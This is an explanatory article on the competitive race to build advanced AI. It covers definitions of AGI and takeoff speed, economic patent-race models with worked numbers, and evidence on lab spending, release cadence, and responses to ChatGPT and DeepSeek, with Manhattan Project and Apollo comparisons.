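# The race to build AI: how competition affects the pace of development, and whether the last step would be sudden or gradual

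## What is being raced for, and what do "sudden" and "gradual" mean?

An AI race is a competition to build some very capable kind of artificial intelligence, in which companies or states expect a large benefit from being first or a large loss from being second. The term usually refers to the contest among a handful of American companies, their Chinese rivals and the governments of the two countries. People who study the race disagree about how much competition speeds up development. They also disagree about the last stretch before *transformative AI* (AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution), which some expect to take weeks and others years. The disagreement is partly about the facts, and partly comes from people using the same words for different things.

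The three largest American developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). All three released new flagship models within a ten-day period in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and the Chinese company Alibaba launched its own in the same period. Other Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 still lagged the American *frontier*, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, but it was good enough to set off a debate in Washington about how to respond, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

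The two governments compete largely through the supply of chips. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply 16,000. The restrictions also push China towards building up its own chip industry, though Liang expected the shortage to last at least three years.

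### Where the finish line might be

A race needs a finish line, which here means an achievement that would give a decisive advantage to whoever reached it first. People disagree about what that achievement is, and some deny that one exists.

OpenAI's goal is *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* gives this definition alongside several others. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, proposed six levels, from no AI to superhuman, and classed ChatGPT as "emerging" AGI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that two people would probably not agree even on the year it was reached. Without an agreed definition,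 it is hard to see how a competitor could know it had won the race.

The automation of AI research is a somewhat sharper candidate for the finish line. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #179 Part 1* that in the summer of 2026 more than 1,290 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI research was close to automation and that companies were racing ahead faster than people could handle. This line gets special attention because of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional in his own name, calls recursion weak when a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as railways carried the materials for laying more railways. He calls it strong when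 the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor without people. Since AI can take over research a piece at a time, there may be no single day on which the line is crossed. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts this in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but still finds it useful to speak of a point at which the process has clearly begun in earnest.

*Superintelligence* is a later milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, defines it in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) as AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

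Other writers define the finish by its effect on rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used the phrase *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes a similar outcome called a unipolar takeoff, in which one system or organisation pulls so far ahead that others may find it practically impossible to catch up. Whether anyone gains such a lead depends on the rivals as much as on the AI, since the same system might be enough to dominate a competitor two years behind but not one two weeks behind.

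Another goal is market leadership. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has argued that his firm should be free to sell to China because America could otherwise lose the race to control the "compute stack", the layers of hardware and software on which AI runs. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* objects that better chips in China mean better Chinese models, and that America's lead in capability of about seven months gives the country time to strengthen its defences before dangerous abilities spread. Selling chips to China could therefore help America in the race for market leadership but hurt it in the race for capability.

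Estimates of the distance between these lines vary widely. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, gave a median date for AGI of 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Answers also depended heavily on how the question was framed, so the wording probably accounts for part of the 69-year gap. The researcher Tom Davidson estimated that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, going from fully automated AI research to superintelligence sometimes takes months, but progress sometimes stalls until more computing power is available. If it does stall, a company could win the race to automate research and still be years from superintelligence.

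Public argument often fails to distinguish between these thresholds. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* collected recent warnings from well-known figures in AI safety. One predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Another saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. A third spoke of evidence that, read naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. These warnings describe three different events, and many of their premises are hotly contested. Mowshowitz's list of things people may be counting down to includes a particular capability, an effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

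### When it starts, how long it lasts, and whether it breaks the trend

The *takeoff* is the period between AI that matches people at much important work and AI that far exceeds them. When forecasters discuss timelines, they are asking when this period will start. The takeoff is sudden if it is short in calendar time and gradual if it is long. It is continuous if progress follows the earlier trend, and discontinuous if progress jumps ahead of that trend.

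The speed, continuity and start date of a takeoff vary independently. CeSIA points out that a fast takeoff can be continuous, if rapid progress follows a predictable pattern, and that a slow one can be discontinuous, if surprising breakthroughs interrupt years of modest improvement. Either could begin next year or in 2060. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares a fast, continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher than the one a millimetre away.

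For years "slow takeoff" meant smooth progress, but *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* says that many readers naturally took it to mean progress that takes more calendar time, when it may take less. If AI improves smoothly, moderately capable systems exist early and can already help with research, whereas if progress depends on one great insight, AI can't help much until that insight comes.

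Bostrom's older scheme classified takeoffs only by duration: slow ones lasted decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. Most of the scenarios people now debate as "fast" or "slow" would be moderate under his scheme.

### Three ways to measure a takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board, proposed an economic test in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), which argued for a gradual course. The test counts the takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while an economy growing at 3% needs about 23 years to double. Daniel Kokotajlo, then writing for the research group AI Impacts and now head of the AI Futures Project, checked the idea against estimates of past world output. He looked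 for any doubling that was not preceded by another doubling that took at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases around the beginnings of agriculture, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Figures for those periods are very rough, but on this evidence a fast takeoff would be the first such doubling in five thousand years.

Output is convenient because statisticians already measure it, but AI could become enormously capable while bottlenecks keep it from raising output. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) therefore counts the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the task and could do it within a year if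 they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run a copy of the AI for every worker replaced.

Davidson admits that his 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. About half of the world's roughly $100 trillion annual output pays for labour, so AI at the 20% mark could add roughly $10 trillion a year. Bostrom timed the period from human-level AI to superintelligence, while Davidson focused mostly on the period before human-level AI, where he thought there was more disagreement. Davidson's measure is harder to calculate than Christiano's because nobody keeps a list of all cognitive tasks, and the tasks change.

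The AI Futures Project uses an even narrower interval. It starts with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places at roughly the point where a company would choose an all-AI research staff over the world's best human team working without AI. It ends with *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This interval isolates recursive self-improvement and leaves out the economy. Outsiders would struggle to observe either end, and the project concedes that its model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly.

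### One growth path, measured three ways

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI output triples every year and simply adds to human output. Suppose, using invented figures, that human output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, while AI output starts at 1.4.

| End of year | Human output | AI output | World output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101 | |
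| 1 | 103 | 4.2 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 12.6 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 37.8 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113.4 | 226 | 54% |
| 5 | 116 | 340.2 | 456 | 102% |

This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. World output more than doubles over the first four years, from 101 to 226, and doesn't double within a single year until the fifth.

Calculating Davidson's window requires two more assumptions. The first is that AI reaches his 20% mark at the end of year 2, when it supplies about a tenth of world output, which is close to what that mark implies. The second is that AI can do all cognitive work by the end of year 4. The window is then two years, which is somewhat shorter than his own model's median of three years and not much longer than many legislatures need to pass a complicated law.

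If a superhuman AI researcher appears at the end of August in year 4, and AI surpasses top experts at virtually everything by the end of December, the AI Futures Project's interval is four months. Most people would call that sudden, yet the path is continuous throughout because AI output grows steadily, tripling each year.

The economic test can also give a different result while the technology stays the same. Suppose slow *adoption* (the spread of AI use through firms, governments and households) keeps AI's contribution close to zero until the end of year 4, and all of it then arrives during year 5. World output goes from 113 to 456 in a single year, with no four-year doubling before it. The takeoff is now fast by Christiano's definition, although the other two intervals are unchanged.

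None of these lengths shows whether progress has left its trend. To see that, we need a scale for measuring capability. The most widely used here is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from 41 benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into one score per model, with more credit for doing well on harder benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. A model's expected result on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply results rise with capability. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Because different models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the researchers can estimate all three quantities together and compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

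Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. The points are arbitrary units, so a ten-point gain doesn't directly measure how much more work a model can do, though Epoch can convert a score into expected results on particular benchmarks. Anthropic keeps an internal version with many tests of its own, and according to the reference entry *Epoch AI*, that version's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

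### How the race and the takeoff affect each other

A lead is the number of months a follower needs to match what the leader can do now, and it matters more when the takeoff is short. On the invented path, a follower seven months behind gets its superhuman AI researcher at the end of March in year 5, three months after the leader's AI has surpassed top experts at everything. The same seven months would look like a modest head start in Davidson's two-year window. Competitors who expect a sudden takeoff therefore have more reason to fight over a small lead. CeSIA also expects a fast takeoff to favour a single winner.

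Rivalry may in turn speed up development, because a developer afraid of coming second has reason to spend more and release sooner. *Diffusion*, the spread of capabilities and know-how from one developer to others, affects both rivalry and the pace of development. If rivals can copy a discovery within weeks, the lead it gives is worth less, so developers have less reason to spend money on making it. But every laboratory can then build on what the others have found, which may speed up the whole field.

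## Does rivalry make research faster in theory?

Economists have modelled races for an invention since the 1970s. Most of these models describe a *patent race*, in which several firms look for the same invention and the first to find it gets most of the profit. They usually predict that rivalry makes the invention arrive sooner. The size of the effect depends heavily on what the loser gets and on how much extra spending speeds up research. Under some conditions, a rival makes no difference or even slows research.

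### Buying a chance of success

In the standard model, a lab spends money for a chance of making a discovery. Its success rate, h, is its chance per year of making the discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. A lab with a constant rate of 0.5 waits 1/0.5 = 2 years on average. Two such labs working independently have a combined rate of 1, so the expected wait for the first success falls to one year. In general, the expected wait is one over the sum of all the labs' rates, and each lab's chance of coming first is its share of that sum.

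How much a lab spends depends on the prize W, its rivals' combined rate a, and the discount rate r, which measures how much value the prize loses with each year of delay. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each lab commits a sum x at the start. Its expected profit is then

W·h/(a + h + r) − x

The discount rate appears alongside the rivals' rate because delay reduces the expected prize in the same way as the risk of losing. Once there are at least two labs, each additional rival makes every lab spend less, since the same money buys a smaller chance of winning. The first success still comes sooner, because the new lab adds more to the combined rate than the others remove by spending less.

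Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reformulation of Loury's model, assumed instead that a lab pays x per year and stops paying as soon as anyone succeeds. Leaving out any entry cost, its expected profit is

(W·h − x)/(a + h + r)

With this change, each lab spends more when it has more rivals. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) explains that a faster rival makes staying in the race less valuable, so a lab has more to gain from winning right away.

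The table compares the two models for a prize of 10, a discount rate of 0.1 and a success rate equal to the square root of spending.

| Labs | Loury: each lab's spending, paid once | Loury: expected wait (years) | Lee and Wilde: each lab's spending per year | Lee and Wilde: expected wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.37 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 11.3 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 0.32 | 16.1 | 0.08 |
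| 4 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 18.4 | 0.06 |

### Rivals and a common owner

Going from one lab to two adds both a lab and competition. We can separate their effects by supposing that one owner runs both labs in Lee and Wilde's model.

Let V be the value of being in the race. Success would add 10 − V, so a lab should speed up until the marginal cost of speed equals that amount. A rate of h costs h² per year, so the marginal cost is 2h, and the lab's best choice satisfies 2h = 10 − V.

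- **One lab.** V = (10h − h²)/(h + 0.1). Putting this into the condition gives h² + 0.2h − 1 = 0, so h is about 0.905 and the expected wait is about 1.1 years.
- **Two labs with one owner.** V = (20h − 2h²)/(2h + 0.1), which leads to 2h² + 0.2h − 1 = 0. Each lab's rate is about 0.66, and the expected wait is 1/1.32, or 0.76 years.
- **Two rivals.** Each lab takes the other's rate as given, and in equilibrium the two rates are equal. V = (10h − h²)/(2h + 0.1), which leads to 3h² − 9.8h − 1 = 0. Each lab's rate is about 3.37, and the expected wait is 1/6.73, or 0.15 years.

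Adding a second lab shortens the wait from 1.1 years to 0.76 even without competition, because running two labs at moderate speed costs less than running one at high speed. Competition between the labs then cuts the wait to less than two months. It makes research five times faster but raises the labs' combined spending 26-fold, from about 0.87 a year to 22.7.

The effect is this large partly because the common owner is patient. A year's delay reduces the value of the prize to the owner by about a tenth, while a lab with a rival could lose the whole prize in that time. With a discount rate of 0.5, the common owner would hurry more and expect to wait 0.37 years. The rivals' expected wait would hardly change, at 0.14 years.

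The example also assumes that speed is cheap. Doubling a lab's success rate takes only four times the money, however fast the lab is already going. If it took sixteen times the money, the common owner would wait 0.80 years and the rivals 0.44, so competition would less than double the speed.

### Leaders, followers and pre-emption

In both models the labs are always level until one of them wins, because past research has no effect on the current chance of success. In models where a lab can get ahead, competition may disappear. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed how an arbitrarily small head start can make a rival quit.

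Suppose that a lab's chance of success grows with experience, that both labs gain experience at the same speed, and that both would expect to lose money if neither ever quit. The lab that started first will be the first to have enough experience to expect a profit even if its rival stays in the race. The follower will still expect a loss at that point, so it will quit. Both labs can foresee this, so the follower quits at the beginning to avoid losing money. The leader then continues alone, without pressure from a rival to work faster.

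This argument fails if the follower can overtake. That can happen when research has several stages, because a lucky follower may finish a stage first, or when each lab sees what the other is doing only after a delay. In one example from Fudenberg and colleagues, labs can advance by zero, one or two steps in each period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Labs that are level near the end both take two steps. A lab that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader slows to one step per period.

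Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, similarly found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added uncertainty about progress, which meant the follower could affect the leader's behavior throughout the race. In that model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes.

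Grossman and Shapiro get a similar pattern from a race with two equally difficult stages, in which a close follower adds far more to the pace than a distant one. With the same prize, costs and discount rate as above, the two labs together spend about 6.4 a year at the start. When one finishes the first stage, it spends somewhat more while the follower halves its spending, and the total falls to about 5.6. If the follower catches up, the total jumps to 22.7.

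This result depends on how knowledge builds up. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003), past research keeps contributing to the chance of success, so a lab that already knows a lot can ease off. The follower eventually works harder than the leader, and total effort doesn't have to peak when the two are level. Doraszelski cites the race to sequence the human genome. After the company Celera challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, the project sharply increased its pace and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003.

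*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which randomly paired players made the most effort, on average, when they were tied. This supports Harris and Vickers, although the experimenters set the rules and the prize, which nobody does for a real invention.

### Duplication, secrecy and imitation

Racing labs spend more than is best for them as a group because, according to Loury, each lab ignores how its own spending lowers the others' chances. If returns to spending increase at first, so that doubling a small budget more than doubles the chance of success, too many labs also enter the race. In the worked example, the two labs have a combined value of about 8.7 under a common owner but only 6.5 as rivals, so competition reduces their value by about a quarter. This counts only the labs' own profits. If the public gains much more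 from the invention than the winner earns, the extra speed could still be worth the money.

The example also assumes that the labs' chances are independent. If both labs pursue the same idea and it turns out to be wrong, both fail, and the second lab has added little.

Rivals also have a reason to hide their results, which makes them more likely to repeat each other's work. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, which models firms that keep their progress secret, this duplication occurs mostly in the early stages. A common owner could let its labs share everything. If sharing doubled each lab's success rate at any level of spending, the common owner's expected wait would fall from 0.76 years to 0.37, which is still longer than the rivals' 0.15. In this example, the pressure to win speeds up research more than secrecy slows it down.

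Imitation can reverse that result. In Doraszelski's model, the loser can earn something by copying the discovery. Suppose the prize is still worth 10 in total, but the loser gets part of it as soon as the winner succeeds. The expected wait in Lee and Wilde's model then changes as follows.

| Winner gets | Loser gets | Expected wait with two rivals (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.24 |
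| 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.33 |

When the winner gets everything, competition makes research five times faster than under a common owner, who takes 0.76 years. But competition slows research when the labs split the prize evenly, because each lab would rather let the other pay for the discovery. Competition and common ownership are equally fast when the winner gets about 57% of the prize. So the effect of rivalry depends mostly on how much better it is to be first than second, which depends on how quickly a follower can copy.

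### The inverted U

Loury noted that earlier theoretical and empirical work had suggested that research does best somewhere between monopoly and perfect competition. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, gave an influential explanation for an inverted U, in which innovation rises and then falls as competition increases.

In their account, competition means how hard firms fight over customers, not how many labs are in a race. Tougher competition cuts the profit that evenly matched firms make by staying level, so they innovate to get ahead. It also cuts the profit a lagging firm would make by catching up, so that firm innovates less. Where competition is weak, the incentive to get ahead dominates. As competition gets tougher, more industries end up with a clear leader and a discouraged follower, and innovation overall can fall.

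This pattern is hard to confirm by comparing industries. *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?* points out that market structure and innovation are determined at the same time. A successful invention may drive competitors out of a market, so finding a lot of innovation in an industry with few firms doesn't show that having few firms caused the innovation.

### What fits AI development

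AI labs spend money both in the way Loury describes and in the way Lee and Wilde describe. A company building a data centre commits much of the cost in advance but can later change how it divides the chips between research and customers. More competition could therefore have mixed effects on each lab's effort, although in both models it shortens the wait for the first success.

Race models that assume past research doesn't matter fit AI poorly, because labs build on their earlier AI systems, code and data. Race models with stages or accumulated knowledge fit better. Labs also see each other's released products more easily than their unreleased work, so a follower is less likely to quit because of a small lead.

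Extra spending also speeds up research less than in the worked example, where competition raises spending 26-fold and nothing limits how much research the money can buy. Labs need chips, and the supply is limited in the short run. DeepSeek, for example, was short of Huawei chips, and more money would not have produced them straight away. When several labs bid for the same chips, some of their extra spending raises the price without speeding up research.

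The assumption of a single winner may be the one that fits AI worst. *The timing of innovation* (Reinganum, 1989) lists a reward for the first inventor among the basic assumptions of these models, but the leading AI companies keep releasing competing products, and customers can switch between them. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead gives each firm a continuing stream of profit that rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, which seems closer to the present market. The race for a single prize would fit better if automated AI research or superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive advantage, though *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that a race to AGI is under way at all.

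In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) applies the theory to AI, assuming that the first lab to finish is likely, but not certain, to win the prize. In the model, a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Two competing labs take about 28 months, three take 18, and four take 15. If every lab had to devote the same share of its computing power to research, the share that was best for the labs as a group would lengthen the race to 69 months.

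These figures illustrate the mechanism and aren't estimates of how much the real race speeds things up. Gan took the 18 months from an AI Futures Project scenario, then adjusted the strength of the contest until three labs would choose that pace. The 69 months also depends on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which gives the labs a strong common reason to slow down. Moderate restraint has a much smaller effect in the same model. Halving the share of computing power that goes to research, from 50% to 25%, only delays the end from 18 months to 22, because the labs' total computing power keeps growing.

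Gan also finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none of them could get ahead. However, the model sets the speed of shared progress by the average of the labs' research efforts, not their sum. Three labs pooling their work therefore progress no faster than one lab working at the same rate, so the model leaves out the main way sharing could speed up the whole field.

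## How much of the present pace of AI development comes from the race?

Competition has brought some AI products to market sooner. Its effect on the underlying research is much harder to measure, because nobody has seen how fast the field would have moved with the same scientists, chips and customers but no rivals. The evidence comes from what companies spend, how often they release models, and a few occasions when a rival suddenly appeared or turned out to be far behind.

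### Spending and its causes

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, pay for much of the world's new AI computing power. Capital spending by large technology companies was $245 billion in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). A Financial Times count, reported by Tom's Hardware in 2026, put the four companies' spending at about $410 billion in 2025 and their plans for 2026 at about $725 billion after first-quarter results. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked how the 2026 plans changed over the year, in billions of dollars:

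| | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The jump in spending began in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, and *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) describes it as the start of an infrastructure race. Apple made no comparable jump, so competition doesn't force every large technology company to spend this way. The timing also fits a simpler explanation, that companies saw from ChatGPT how many people would use such a product.

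Customer demand is part of the cause. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that revenue at Microsoft's cloud business had grown 48% in a year, and that the company's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Revenue grew much faster than capital spending, though from a far lower base.

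Demand and rivalry overlap because AI labs are big cloud customers. If Amazon builds a data centre for Anthropic, it is serving a customer that is racing OpenAI. Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had made commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly for computing power, and expected to end the year with annualised revenue of just over $20 billion. Plans on that scale depend on investors, who also respond to the race. According to a Reuters analysis summarised by Reporter.gr, each new capability can help a lab justify its next funding round.

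The companies are also competing for different things. Amazon and Microsoft account for more than half of the planned spending for 2026, yet the heads of both have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier, as Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* Both are large investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, and both still have teams working on their own frontier models. They compete mainly for cloud customers. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) calls such spending partly defensive, since a cloud company that doesn't invest may lose its customers' workloads and its partnerships with AI labs.

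Google's behaviour is stronger evidence of rivalry. It added AI to its search engine to stay relevant as chatbots became popular, and this has made search less profitable, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Without competitors, Google would have had little reason to accept lower profits from its most important product.

Shareholders' enthusiasm can't explain why the spending continued in late 2026. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in one day after its October results, and Amazon's fell about 7%, but neither company cut its plans for the year. Lenders were more willing, buying $218 billion of bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

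Cheaper hardware is another possible cause, since the price of computing power has historically fallen by about 30% a year. But in early 2026, Todd found that the price had risen by about 30% in four months. Falling prices can help explain the long-run growth in computing power, but not why companies kept buying more as it became more expensive.

The computing power used to train the largest models was already growing quickly before ChatGPT. Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated in 2024 that it had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Most of that period came before the present race, so the race doesn't seem to have started the trend. It may have kept the trend going, because each fivefold increase costs far more than the one before, and a company without rivals might have stopped paying for them.

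### Release dates and record scores

Labs now release models much more often. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 67 flagship releases from seven labs and found that the average gap between them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Much of the drop came from more labs entering the field. Individual labs sped up less. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 29 in 2026 and OpenAI's from 103 to 35, while Google's grew longer in 2026. Part of the drop also came from labs releasing small updates as soon as they were ready instead of saving them for a large annual release, a switch they can make only once.

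SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), which left out minor updates, found that only Anthropic and OpenAI released models at a steadily rising rate. Google and DeepSeek have the same competitors, so competition alone can't explain the difference. Better funding, better management, a decision to release more often, and AI's help with research could all contribute to it.

A better measure of the frontier's speed is how often, and by how much, models beat the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI lists nine record-setting models between June 10, 2025 and June 9, 2026. The record rose 7.6 points over the first four gaps between them, which averaged 46 days, and 7.4 points over the last four, which averaged 45. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, but there is no sign here that the frontier sped up along with the releases.

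Over a longer period, progress did speed up. Epoch finds that the index began rising faster in early 2024, about a year after capital spending jumped. Larger budgets could have caused this, but so could new training methods that labs would have found anyway.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had the technology for a chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It had presented LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in May 2021 but given the public only limited access. Google announced a chatbot called Bard on February 6, 2023, and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on March 21. Bard initially ran on a smaller version of LaMDA.

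Google released a chatbot less than four months after ChatGPT came out, using LaMDA, a technology it had shown almost two years earlier. ChatGPT can't have led Google to invent LaMDA, but it very probably made Google release the chatbot sooner. It is unclear how much sooner, since Google might have launched one in 2023 or 2024 anyway. Siegler says the company was caught unprepared despite what should have been a head start of several years. It also had reasons to wait, because a chatbot could give wrong answers under Google's name and draw people away from the search pages where it sold advertising.

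The pressure then changed how Google organized its research. In April 2023 the company merged its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, and the combined lab released the first Gemini models that December. Ending duplication between the labs may well have sped up their work. Without ChatGPT, Google would have had less reason to merge them when it did, although nobody knows how long Gemini would have taken otherwise.

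An earlier release can also lead others to invent things sooner. ChatGPT brought money and researchers into the field, and some of that money paid for later models. Both would have come even if OpenAI had been the only company able to build a chatbot, so rivalry accounts for only part of the effect of ChatGPT's release.

### The response to DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, on January 20, 2025. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Nvidia's shares fell 17% as investors considered whether AI would need fewer chips than they had thought.

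On January 28 Altman called R1 impressive and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", quoted in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025). Three days later OpenAI released its o3-mini model, which Firstpost's *OpenAI launches o3-Mini model for free in response to DeepSeek's R1* (2025) presented as a reply to DeepSeek.

The dates don't support this. Altman had written on January 17, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini would be released in about two weeks, as BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* pointed out. It was released exactly two weeks after he wrote that. R1 may have affected the price or who got access, but it can hardly have changed the release date by more than a few days.

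R1 more plausibly affected openness. Pastor reported that Altman conceded soon afterwards that OpenAI had lost some of its lead and might have been on the wrong side of history about open source. OpenAI later published the weights of some models, the trained numbers that let others run them. But the cause is disputed, and an observer quoted by Fortune (2025) didn't see OpenAI's plan for an open model as a big reaction to DeepSeek.

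R1 didn't reduce spending on chips either. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga attributes this mostly to demand, as people used AI more when it became cheaper and newer kinds of tasks needed more tokens. Such demand would raise spending on chips even if the labs weren't racing.

The same question came up in July 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Moonshot's Kimi K3. Some commentators suspected that American labs hold back finished models to release in response to competitors, though Taboga found no public evidence of this. Developing a frontier model takes longer than a few days, so K3 could have affected only the timing of Opus 5's release.

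### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The projects to build an atomic bomb and land people on the Moon each took about 0.4% of US GDP at their peaks, according to Levin and Maas's *Roadmap to a Roadmap*. Large scientific projects without a military or political rival have cost far less. The Large Hadron Collider, for example, took about ten years to build at an average of $475 million a year. Rivalry explains only part of the difference, because a country at war would have wanted an atomic bomb whether or not its enemy was building one.

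The Manhattan Project grew out of fear of a German bomb, which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about in an August 1939 letter. The US Army took over the work in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb less than three years later. Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme, but the Americans didn't know this. In late 1944, captured documents convinced Allied investigators that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the bomb, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered. By then the purpose was to use the bomb against Japan.

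Apollo depended more directly on its rival. Six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into space in April 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a Moon landing within the decade. NASA's annual budget rose from under $1 billion in 1961 to almost $6 billion in 1966. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told the head of NASA that he wasn't that interested in space and that beating the Soviet Union was what justified the cost. The Soviet leadership didn't formally approve its own landing programme until August 1964, so for three years the United States was racing an opponent that hadn't committed to the same goal.

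Rivalry also changed Apollo's schedule. In 1968, NASA sent Apollo 8 into lunar orbit earlier than planned, because the lunar lander was delayed and reports suggested that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon. NASA's budget was already falling, because most of the development work was done. After the United States won the race, NASA cancelled three further landings.

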